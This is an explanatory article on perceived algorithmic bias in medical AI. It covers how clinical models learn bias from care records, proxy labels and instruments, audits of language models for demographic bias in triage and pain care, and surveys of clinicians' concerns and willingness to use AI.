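# Perceived algorithmic bias and clinicians' trust in medical AI

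## Clinical models and the clinicians who use them

In medicine, perceived algorithmic bias is a clinician's belief that a computer model serves some groups of patients worse than others. The belief may be right or wrong about any given model. Clinicians who hold it usually reason that models learn from records of past care, that doctors and hospitals have not treated all patients equally well, and that the models will therefore repeat the unequal treatment. Judging this reasoning requires some knowledge of how developers build the models and how clinicians use them in daily work.

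A clinical model takes in information about a patient and returns a number, a marked-up image or a few paragraphs of text that a clinician can use in deciding about care. For decades experts wrote the rules of such programs by hand, but most current models get their rules by machine learning. Developers collect many past cases, called the training data, and a computer searches them for the pattern that best connects what the hospital knew about each patient with a recorded answer, called the label, such as a diagnosis in the chart. The model then applies this pattern to a new patient and returns a prediction. Predictions can be about the present as well as the future, so "this mammogram shows a cancer" is a prediction.

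### A risk score, an image reader and a language model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics lower the death rate, so hospitals want early warning. Many in the United States get it from the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic Systems' electronic record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that some 731 hospitals were using the model's second version by August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each hospital sets a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

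Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the model silently at three hospitals around Boston, so that no clinician saw its scores, and set the threshold at 25. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays. The model flagged 650 of these in advance and missed 399, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 62%. The score also crossed the threshold in about one in eight of the roughly 30,900 stays without sepsis, producing some 3,800 false alarms. A clinician who answered every flag would therefore have found about six patients without sepsis for each patient with it. The ratio is this high mainly because sepsis is rare, so even a modest error rate among the many patients without it produces more false alarms than correct alerts.

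Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. A given score also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. At the four health systems that Wong's team studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the model hour by hour through each stay, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward would experience, they found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

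An overall figure can also hide differences between groups of patients, so researchers report subgroup performance, a model's accuracy measured separately for each group. In the Boston data, sensitivity was 67% in patients over 69 and 35% in those under 34. Across racial groups, it was between 57% and 63%.

Transpara, a commercial system for mammograms, scores each examination for cancer risk and marks suspicious spots on the image. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* reports that Transpara's makers have calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations fall into each step of a ten-step scale. Steps 1 to 7 count as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate, and 10 as elevated. A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI tested how such scores work in practice. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group,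 one radiologist read each low-risk image and two read each high-risk image, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks.

In a trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. False alarms were about equally common, affecting 1.5% of women with AI support and 1.4% without it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). This evidence is about as strong as any for a clinical model, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity, so its data cannot show whether the gain was equal across racial and ethnic groups.

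Language models learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing, and developers then train them further to give useful answers. A clinician can ask a model about a drug dose or have it turn a recorded consultation into a draft visit note. According to a *JAMA* study summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, had 355 monthly users among US clinicians in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

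A language model of this kind has no threshold and no single sensitivity, so measuring its accuracy requires someone to judge whether each answer is right. The *JAMA* study did not attempt that. *When the answer will be there* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the study, points out that it measured use and not outcomes. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

### Labels as traces of past care

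A label often records what a clinician did rather than a fact about the patient's body. In the Boston study, a patient counted as having sepsis when clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, and a short bedside score of organ function had worsened by at least two points. Epic's developers had used the same definition to build the model. Two of its three conditions are orders, which doctors and nurses place only if they suspect infection. Wong and colleagues used a similar definition in their own study and acknowledge that it left out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. Data like these count such patients as not having sepsis. The label can also depend on the model, since an alert may prompt the orders that are later used to identify sepsis. Wong's team checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not shifted after the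 new version was introduced.

Mammography labels are more reliable, because a diagnosis of cancer normally rests on a tissue sample. But someone has to notice something before a sample is taken. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* counts an examination as showing cancer if doctors diagnosed one after calling the woman back, or if a cancer came to light within 24 months of a normal result. For language models, the closest thing to a label is the next word in a text someone wrote, so the training data are a record of how people have written about medicine and patients.

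The data a model uses can also reflect human judgement. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such data alone could predict patients' outcomes. The researchers used 42.9 million admissions to US hospitals and gave their model patients' demographic details, some facts known at admission, and the first day's billing charges. The charges listed the tests and drugs each patient had received, but no test results, blood pressure or doctors' notes. The researchers compared the model with published ones that drew on full medical records, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. For death in hospital, the billing model scored 0.89 and the best full-record model 0.95. For readmission within 30 days, the scores were 0.71 and 0.77.

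The two sets of models used different patients and hospitals, so the gap is only approximate, but the result suggests that much of what such models pick up is the clinician's suspicion. A doctor who orders a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) is already worried about a heart attack, so the order itself gives the model evidence of that worry before any result arrives. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients whose white blood cell count was normal but had been ordered at an odd hour were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with abnormal counts.

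Clinicians are plainly right to worry that a model can learn bias from medical records. If doctors were slower to suspect sepsis in one group of patients, the records would show less sepsis in that group than there was, and a model trained on them could acquire a learned bias, a systematic error against that group. How often this happens, and by which routes, has to be measured.

### Who meets these models, and what they do with them

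A ward nurse or an emergency physician gets sepsis alerts, a radiologist gets scored mammograms, and a family doctor may consult a language model. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical information software, in which 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses reported using generative AI every day, while 9% of doctors and 18% of nurses never used it. On OpenEvidence, nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month, and physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers. Nonalgorithmic reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, lay outside the asker's own field. This matters for trust because clinicians are least able to spot wrong answers outside their own field.

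A clinician can follow a model's output, weigh it against other evidence, override it, or never open it. Reliance means letting the output change the decision, so following or weighing an output counts as reliance if the clinician would otherwise have decided differently. How much choice clinicians have depends on the tool. They can choose whether to query a language model, but sepsis alerts appear automatically, although staff who tire of false alarms can often mute them for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to tell sick patients from well ones fell almost to chance, probably because muting after early false alarms also silenced later, more accurate alerts.

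In the Swedish trial, part of the reliance on AI was built into the workflow. The AI's score determined whether a second radiologist read an image, regardless of what the first thought of the software. The first radiologist could still disagree with the AI's marks, and ecancer quotes the trial's first author as saying that at least one human reader remains necessary.

### How common use is in 2026

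The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them between January 15 and February 2, 2026. In the resulting *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question reported some awareness or use of AI in their practice. This figure combines the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. O'Reilly (2026), in the AMA's news article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, calls the 81% a "use rate" and says that it has more than doubled since 2023. The share who named at least one use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, so it slightly less than doubled.

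What physicians use AI for matters more here than how many do.

| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
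| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most discussion of biased medical AI is about assistive diagnosis, which ranks last of the seven uses at 17%. Its use may grow: among physicians who thought it relevant to their practice, about 45% already used it or expected to by the end of the year. The 17% could also be too low, since a doctor whose hospital runs a sepsis alert in the background may not think of it as AI, and one who asks a chatbot about a rash may tick "summaries of medical research" instead. All the figures are self-reported by volunteers, and after 2024 the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to count partly completed questionnaires, so small changes between years mean little.

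Other surveys have found roughly similar levels of AI use. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, put use among its physician members at 63% in January 2026, according to TechTarget. By November, more than half of the physicians in a new Doximity survey were using AI every day. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a shift in use from paperwork towards clinical questions, mainly literature searches. The AMA's figures are now ten months old and probably understate current use.

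In the AMA survey, 76% of physicians said AI gives them some advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, though 40% felt as much concern as excitement. Patient privacy was the only area where more physicians expected AI to harm than help. When asked what would make adoption easier, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. They ranked clear rules on legal liability as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust. The questionnaire also asked about AI's effect on equity, but the AMA's report doesn't include those results, so it doesn't show how many of these physicians suspect bias.

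The form bias takes depends on how clinicians use a model. A diagnostic model with a learned bias misses more disease in one group, and anyone with outcome data can count the misses, though problems with the labels can distort the count. A biased chart summary might omit a patient's complaint of pain or repeat a disparaging phrase from an old note, and no later test result would expose it. A summary of research can be accurate and still mislead about patients whom the original trials hardly enrolled. A physician's willingness to let software draft discharge letters is therefore little evidence of whether a risk score would change their mind about a diagnosis.

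The belief that models inherit human bias may make clinicians less willing to rely on them. Researchers can find out whether it does by observing how clinicians behave, provided they distinguish belief, trust and reliance. A doctor may distrust an alert and order the antibiotics anyway, or praise a tool in a questionnaire and never open it. Whether the belief should make clinicians less willing to rely on a particular model depends on how biased that model is and how the same clinician would have treated the same patients without it.

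## How medical models learn bias from human records

Every model misjudges some patients. A model has learned a bias when its mistakes fall more heavily on one group than on others and it picked up that tendency from its training data. Unequal outputs aren't necessarily biased. If older patients really do get sepsis more often, a model that gives them higher risk scores is correct.

Medical models learn bias from records of doctors' unequal treatment of patients, which is what clinicians who worry about biased AI usually have in mind. Models can also become biased because of faulty instruments, small samples or use at a different hospital, even if every doctor in the training data was impartial. The remedy depends on the source of the bias. Collecting more records helps when a group's sample is too small, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

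### Labels that repeat a missed diagnosis

Human judgement enters a medical model most directly through its training labels, because a patient whose illness no doctor suspected is recorded as healthy.

Clinicians' decisions have differed between groups of patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency department study in which men and women had similar pain scores, but 67% of men and 60% of women received a painkiller, and 56% of men and 45% of women received an opioid. *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Woite and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital that researchers often use to build models. In these records, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received invasive ventilation significantly less often than similarly ill White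 patients. A model trained on such records to predict who gets a painkiller or a ventilator will also learn these gaps.

Such a bias can be completely hidden when a model is checked against the records it learned from. In an invented example, a health system looks after 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of each have heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the men and 60 of the women. A developer trains a model on these records, and it flags the same 90 men and 60 women. Compared with the records, the model makes no errors, yet it misses 10 men and 40 women who have heart failure.

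| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have heart failure | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis, all flagged by the model | 90 | 60 |
| Sensitivity when tested on the records | 90 of 90 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Sensitivity against the truth | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Heart failure among patients the model did not flag | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 40 of 940 (4.3%) |

Ordinary validation misses the gap because the test labels come from the same records as the training data. Developers usually set some of the records aside, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels in the part they set aside. The 40 undiagnosed women are labeled healthy there, the model also classes them as healthy, and those predictions count as correct. Reporting subgroup performance, the usual advice, doesn't help here, since the model scores 100% for both sexes.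 Testing at a second hospital helps only if doctors there diagnose women better.

The test can give a better model a lower score. Suppose a rival model also finds 30 of the 40 missed women. Judged against the records, these are false alarms, so the share of flagged women whom the records confirm falls from 100% to 67%. A developer who picked the model with the higher validation score would pick the one that misses more women. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, make the general point that people train and validate these tools on data from a medical system that has discriminated, yet the outputs look objective.

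Real models copy records imperfectly, which can help patients. To separate the 60 diagnosed women from the 40 undiagnosed ones, a model needs some clue, such as whether a doctor ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart. Suppose the model sees only physical signs, which are the same in all 200 patients with heart failure and absent in everyone else. It learns that 150 of the 200 were diagnosed and gives all 200 a 75% risk. Any threshold below 75% flags them all, including the 50 the doctors missed. If the developer adds sex to the inputs, the model will give the men 90% and the women 60%, and a threshold of 70% will flag every man and no woman.

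Leaving sex out solves the problem in this simple case. It works less well in practice, because blood values, prescriptions and body measurements often let a model infer a patient's sex, and because the women whom doctors miss may be the ones with unusual symptoms. Finding the gap requires labels that don't depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as results from scanning a random sample of patients whether or not they seem ill. Few developers have such data. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) checked by hand the urgency labels that staff had given patients in a German emergency department, and found that about 30% were wrong. When labels are this unreliable, a model's measured accuracy depends as much on the staff's labelling as on the model.

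### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case of learned bias in medicine involved a proxy label, which stands in for what the developer wants to predict. Outside researchers rarely get a commercial product's inputs, outputs and eventual patient outcomes, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained all three for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which studied a product that hospitals across the United States were using.

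The product helped select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each year it calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered roughly 200 million Americans a year.

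The programmes were for the people with the greatest health needs, but no single entry in a claims database records need, so the developers trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed sensible because sicker people usually cost more, and it was standard in the industry.

Obermeyer's team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They first checked the scores against the costs the model was built to predict. The scores were well calibrated, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

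Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

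Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, on average $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate illness in Black patients. Some of the spending gap probably came from clinicians, and the authors mention discrimination and strained relationships between doctors and patients. They also mention transport, work, childcare and other barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care even when insured. So the cost label reflected some clinical judgement, along with much that clinicians did not decide.

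The researchers next trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each was trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

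The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The remaining gap could be larger than it looks, because only conditions recorded by a doctor count, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. The blood tests and blood pressure readings partly guard against this, but they too exist only for patients who came in.

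This often-cited case is a poor model for bias in general because someone could find the error by comparing two columns of data the hospital already held, and correct it by using the better one. That fix isn't possible in the heart-failure example because there is no better column to switch to.

### Instruments, small groups and new hospitals

Some errors enter the data before any clinician forms an opinion. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Gameiro and colleagues cite a study of MIMIC-IV in which the device missed low oxygen more often in Black and Hispanic patients, perhaps because manufacturers had calibrated it mainly on people with lighter skin. A model that treats the readings as accurate will rate these patients as healthier than they are, as would a careful and fair-minded doctor who relied on the same device.

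A model can also learn too little about a group that is rare in its training data. Training reduces the model's total error, and a group that makes up 2% of the cases contributes little to that total, so patterns found only in that group have little influence. Roller and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about the same as the death rate, the model scored 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

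Group size alone doesn't explain the lower score for Black patients. They made up 9% of the data, while Hispanic patients made up 3% and Asian patients 2%, and the model scored 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.56 for Asian patients. Part of the drop for Black patients comes from their lower death rate (9%, against 13% of all patients), because this measure tends to fall as the outcome gets rarer. Scores for small groups also vary widely with just a few deaths. The gap between White and Black patients was statistically significant, but the gaps between White and Hispanic patients, White and Asian patients, and men and women were not. More data may well not fix a lower score for a minority group.

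Distribution shift is a difference between the patients a model was trained on and those it is used on. The Epic sepsis model's thresholds differ greatly between health systems, which shows how much performance can vary by site. Shift becomes bias when the unfamiliar patients belong mostly to one group, as when a model trained on mainly White patients at one Boston hospital is used at a clinic with few White patients. Newer models may be less affected by shift. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional machine learning on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and found the language models more robust to both distribution shift and missing data.

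A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the disease. For instance, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model trained on X-rays taken after treatment can learn to recognise the drain. It then does well in testing but misses patients who still need treatment. If one group waits longer for treatment, the model misses collapsed lungs in that group more often.

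Shortcuts can also reflect human judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing records to show that models learn a good deal from which tests doctors order. Gameiro and colleagues report that staff in MIMIC-IV measured blood glucose more often in men, in Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients who spoke English well. They suggest that language barriers may explain the last difference. A model that treats frequent testing as a sign of serious illness would then underestimate how ill patients with poor English are, even if every diagnosis in the record were correct.

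### Race and sex in older equations

Researchers deliberately wrote race into some clinical formulas long before machine learning was common in hospitals. The best-known case is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function.

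The multiplier could change a patient's care. Adults in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at an eGFR of 20 or below. A patient whose creatinine gave a value of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex had a value of 20.9 and did not. A 2021 revision of the equation dropped race and kept age and sex. This judgement came from researchers rather than a doctor at the bedside, and they published it, so critics could find and dispute it. A model trained on old records takes in the adjusted eGFR values without any notice of the adjustment.

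Removing a variable is not always fair, though. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level usually means weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man. Roller and colleagues found that a model predicting the failure of transplanted kidneys did worse for women (0.49) than for men (0.61), and suggested that one reason might be its use of creatinine levels not adjusted for sex.

Language models are trained on textbooks and articles that contain the old equations. Young and Matthews describe a 2023 study in which Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medicine, five times each. Every model produced some debunked claims, and the answers varied from one attempt to the next.

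### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

A language model has no column of labels to inspect, so researchers test it for bias by writing a clinical case, changing only the words that describe the patient's race, sex or income, and comparing the model's answers.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with different patient descriptions and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and more likely to offer advanced scans to high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the models recommended mental health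 assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and that the patterns appeared in all nine models. An added instruction reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on this test. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases, each with 32 patient descriptions and one version without any. It recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also assigned higher urgency and less advanced testing to several marginalised groups.

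In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) focused on patients' sex. They took 9,346 real emergency cases from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, gave the patients invented first names, and made a second version of each case with the sex and name swapped. Five models then assigned every version an urgency level from 1 to 5. The direction ratio in the table is the number of cases in which the female version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the male version did. A ratio of 1 means this happened equally often to both sexes.

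| Model | Answer changed when sex was swapped | Direction ratio | Answer changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

With name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a case should be almost identical, so most of the changes in the last column are presumably noise, and some of those in the first column may be too. Language models choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews measured this noise directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer about as often when the cases contained no hint of sex as when sex was swapped. The better evidence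 of bias in that model is the ratio of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level to pairs in which the man did, which fell from 2.15 to 1.00 once the hints were removed. With sex swapped, the woman got the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10.

DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed an ordinary check for group differences, because among patients it gave the same urgency level, women and men were admitted to hospital at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling models to be fair had mixed results. The instruction lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but GPT-4.1-Nano changed its answer in 38% of pairs, up from 10%.

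The newest work on pain has found less effect of race. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 50 clinician-written cases and six of their own. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races. Some versions stated race and sex, and others only hinted at them through a name, in case explicit labels made the models less likely to show bias. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same symptoms. On the clinician-written cases, pain ratings differed by no more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than asking the same question again.

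These results rule out a large racial bias in how those models rated pain, on those cases and with that one prompt. The evidence on opioids is weaker. The tests could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points on the six cases or about 16 on the 50 clinician-written cases. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment by race and sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested that women needed less pain medication. The newer Qwen models in the November panel did not show this pattern.

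Social circumstances seem to affect models' decisions more than race does. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that in one set-up, mentioning active substance use changed the urgency level in 26% of cases, usually lowering it, while a Hispanic label changed it in 16%. Stating that the patient did not use substances changed it in 13%, which again suggests considerable noise. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit, checked against patients' outcomes, in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes of priority but race, language and insurance did not. This kind of bias is harder to judge because homelessness can be a sound reason to treat someone differently, while race rarely is.

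Language models' errors sometimes lean the same way as clinicians', as when they favour richer patients for scans or assign less urgent levels to women with chest pain, but not always. In the pain study, the few differences that stayed significant within a single model all favoured Black patients, whom doctors have tended to undertreat. UCSF notes that the patterns in the 2025 study did not match what real doctors would recommend. Gemini-3-Flash's bias against women was strongest over the age of 65 and absent under 45, although younger women fare worst relative to men in heart attack care. Some of the models' behaviour must therefore have sources other than clinicians' habits. Nobody has traced these sources, but they may include how people write about certain groups or later training meant to make the models careful about identity.

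All of these tests used written cases, and none included the largest commercial models of late 2026, so they are only a rough guide to what a clinician would meet today. The version a hospital installs also matters. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma model in a compressed local copy and through a commercial service, and it recommended the high opioid dose for a White man in 6% of cases in one and 31% in the other. Different software and prompt formats may explain part of that gap. A hospital could run the test on its own set-up at little expense, since the researchers paid $14.68 for the answers they bought from commercial services.

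## What clinicians mean when they say they worry about bias

To measure learned bias, researchers need outcome data, counts for each patient group, and labels that don't repeat the bias. Clinicians seldom have any of these for the model used on their ward, but they still form an opinion of how biased it is. This perceived bias can be higher or lower than the measured bias. The care-management product that Obermeyer's team studied had a large bias regardless of what its users thought. A doctor who assumed that language models rate Black patients' pain lower than White patients' would have been wrong about the models in Young and Matthews's pain study, at least on the cases it used.

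Several other concerns resemble perceived bias. If a sepsis alert misses 38% of cases in every group of patients, a doctor has good reason to fear its errors, but it isn't biased against any group. A doctor who believes that an alert misses far more cases in young patients than in old ones, as the Epic model did in Boston, perceives bias, with or without figures to support the belief. Perceived fairness is a judgement about whether the model treats groups justly, and the same doctor may think the alert fair despite the gap, perhaps because doctors miss sepsis in the young too. Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, whichever group the patient belongs to. A nurse who fears it worries that colleagues will follow a wrong alert.

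The word "bias" adds to the confusion because fields use it differently. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) notes that statisticians mean a systematic error, whatever its cause, while social scientists mean a leaning in human thought, such as a prejudice. The paper reports interviews with 72 people who develop, sell, regulate or use medical AI, 22 of them clinicians. Most, especially the clinicians and regulators, thought algorithmic bias was a real problem. A small group agreed that models are biased but thought the benefits outweighed the harm, or that human bias was worse. One entrepreneur complained of "biased old doctors". People in this group perceive bias but not much unfairness, so a questionnaire that asks only whether AI is biased would count them among AI's critics.

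### One tick box, several worries

Most questionnaires cover bias in a single item. For *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* (2026), Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues asked 62 mental health professionals in the United States in late 2024 to tick their concerns about AI from a list. Of the 61 who answered, 41 (67%) ticked "hidden bias" and 47 (77%) ticked inaccurate outcomes or hallucinations. The researchers deliberately left "AI" undefined, so one person may have had a therapy chatbot in mind and another a program that writes up notes. "Hidden bias" also does not specify whose bias it is or whom it harms. The abstract calls the same answer "algorithmic bias", which is narrower than what respondents ticked.

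When researchers ask for more detail, the answers vary. In *Artificial Intelligence Competencies and Educational Needs Among ERNICA Members*, Till, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) surveyed a European network for rare congenital conditions. Most of the 89 respondents were doctors. Asked what causes bias in AI algorithms, 81% chose biased data collection, 71% misinterpretation of data by algorithms, 64% poor data quality or preparation, and 62% a lack of diversity in the training data. Only the last of these clearly concerns groups of patients, and misinterpretation of data is ordinary error.

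In the same survey, 12 of the 89 respondents were extremely concerned about data bias, 21 very concerned, 44 moderately concerned, 11 slightly concerned and one not concerned. The share who "worry about bias" is therefore 99% if any concern counts and 37% if only the very or extremely concerned are included.

Researchers also classify the answers differently. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 600 physicians in 19 Chinese provinces, conducted in the summer of 2024, in which 54.7% agreed that flaws in algorithms cause bias in healthcare. The paper groups this statement under "fairness concerns" with another, that uneven adoption of AI widens the digital divide, which 63.3% agreed with. Physicians could reasonably agree with the second statement even if a model were perfectly unbiased, as long as only big-city hospitals could afford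 it. The paper also lists algorithmic bias among the causes of misdiagnosis, which it classes as a risk to patients' bodies, so it treats bias as both a kind of unfairness and a source of error.

Clinicians sometimes use "bias" to mean poor data in general. Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, ran workshops with patients, technical experts and six doctors. Under the theme of AI bias, the doctors talked about colleagues who have no time to ask about every symptom, and about a balance test that gives different results from one examination to the next. Such faults produce a learned bias only if they affect one group of patients more than others. The workshops' example of racial bias came from a technical expert.

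Some people who tick a bias box are thinking of noisy data, and some who tick only "errors" may be thinking of errors that affect particular groups of patients. The share of clinicians who believe that models repeat human prejudice could therefore be higher or lower than any of these percentages.

### Worry and willingness among American academic physicians

A University of California, Los Angeles survey came closer to measuring that belief, because one of its answer options named human bias. Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, surveyed 941 physicians in 18 specialties at US teaching hospitals between January and November 2023, of whom 557 were residents and 384 were fully trained. From a list of reservations about AI, 742 (78.9%) chose clinical errors made by AI, and 583 (62.0%) chose the risk that AI would replicate and perpetuate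 human biases.

The researchers also asked about willingness to use AI, but only of the 795 physicians whose workplace didn't allow it or who didn't know whether it did. Of these, 651 (81.9%) said they would use it if allowed to. At first sight this seems inconsistent, since most of the sample feared biased AI.

Only 358 of the 941 physicians did not tick the bias box, so at least 293 of the 651 who were willing to use AI must have ticked it. Worry about bias therefore doesn't necessarily stop a physician from wanting to use AI. The totals don't show whether it makes physicians less willing, because all 144 of the unwilling physicians could have ticked the box, or none of them. Finding out would take a table of one answer against the other, which the paper doesn't include.

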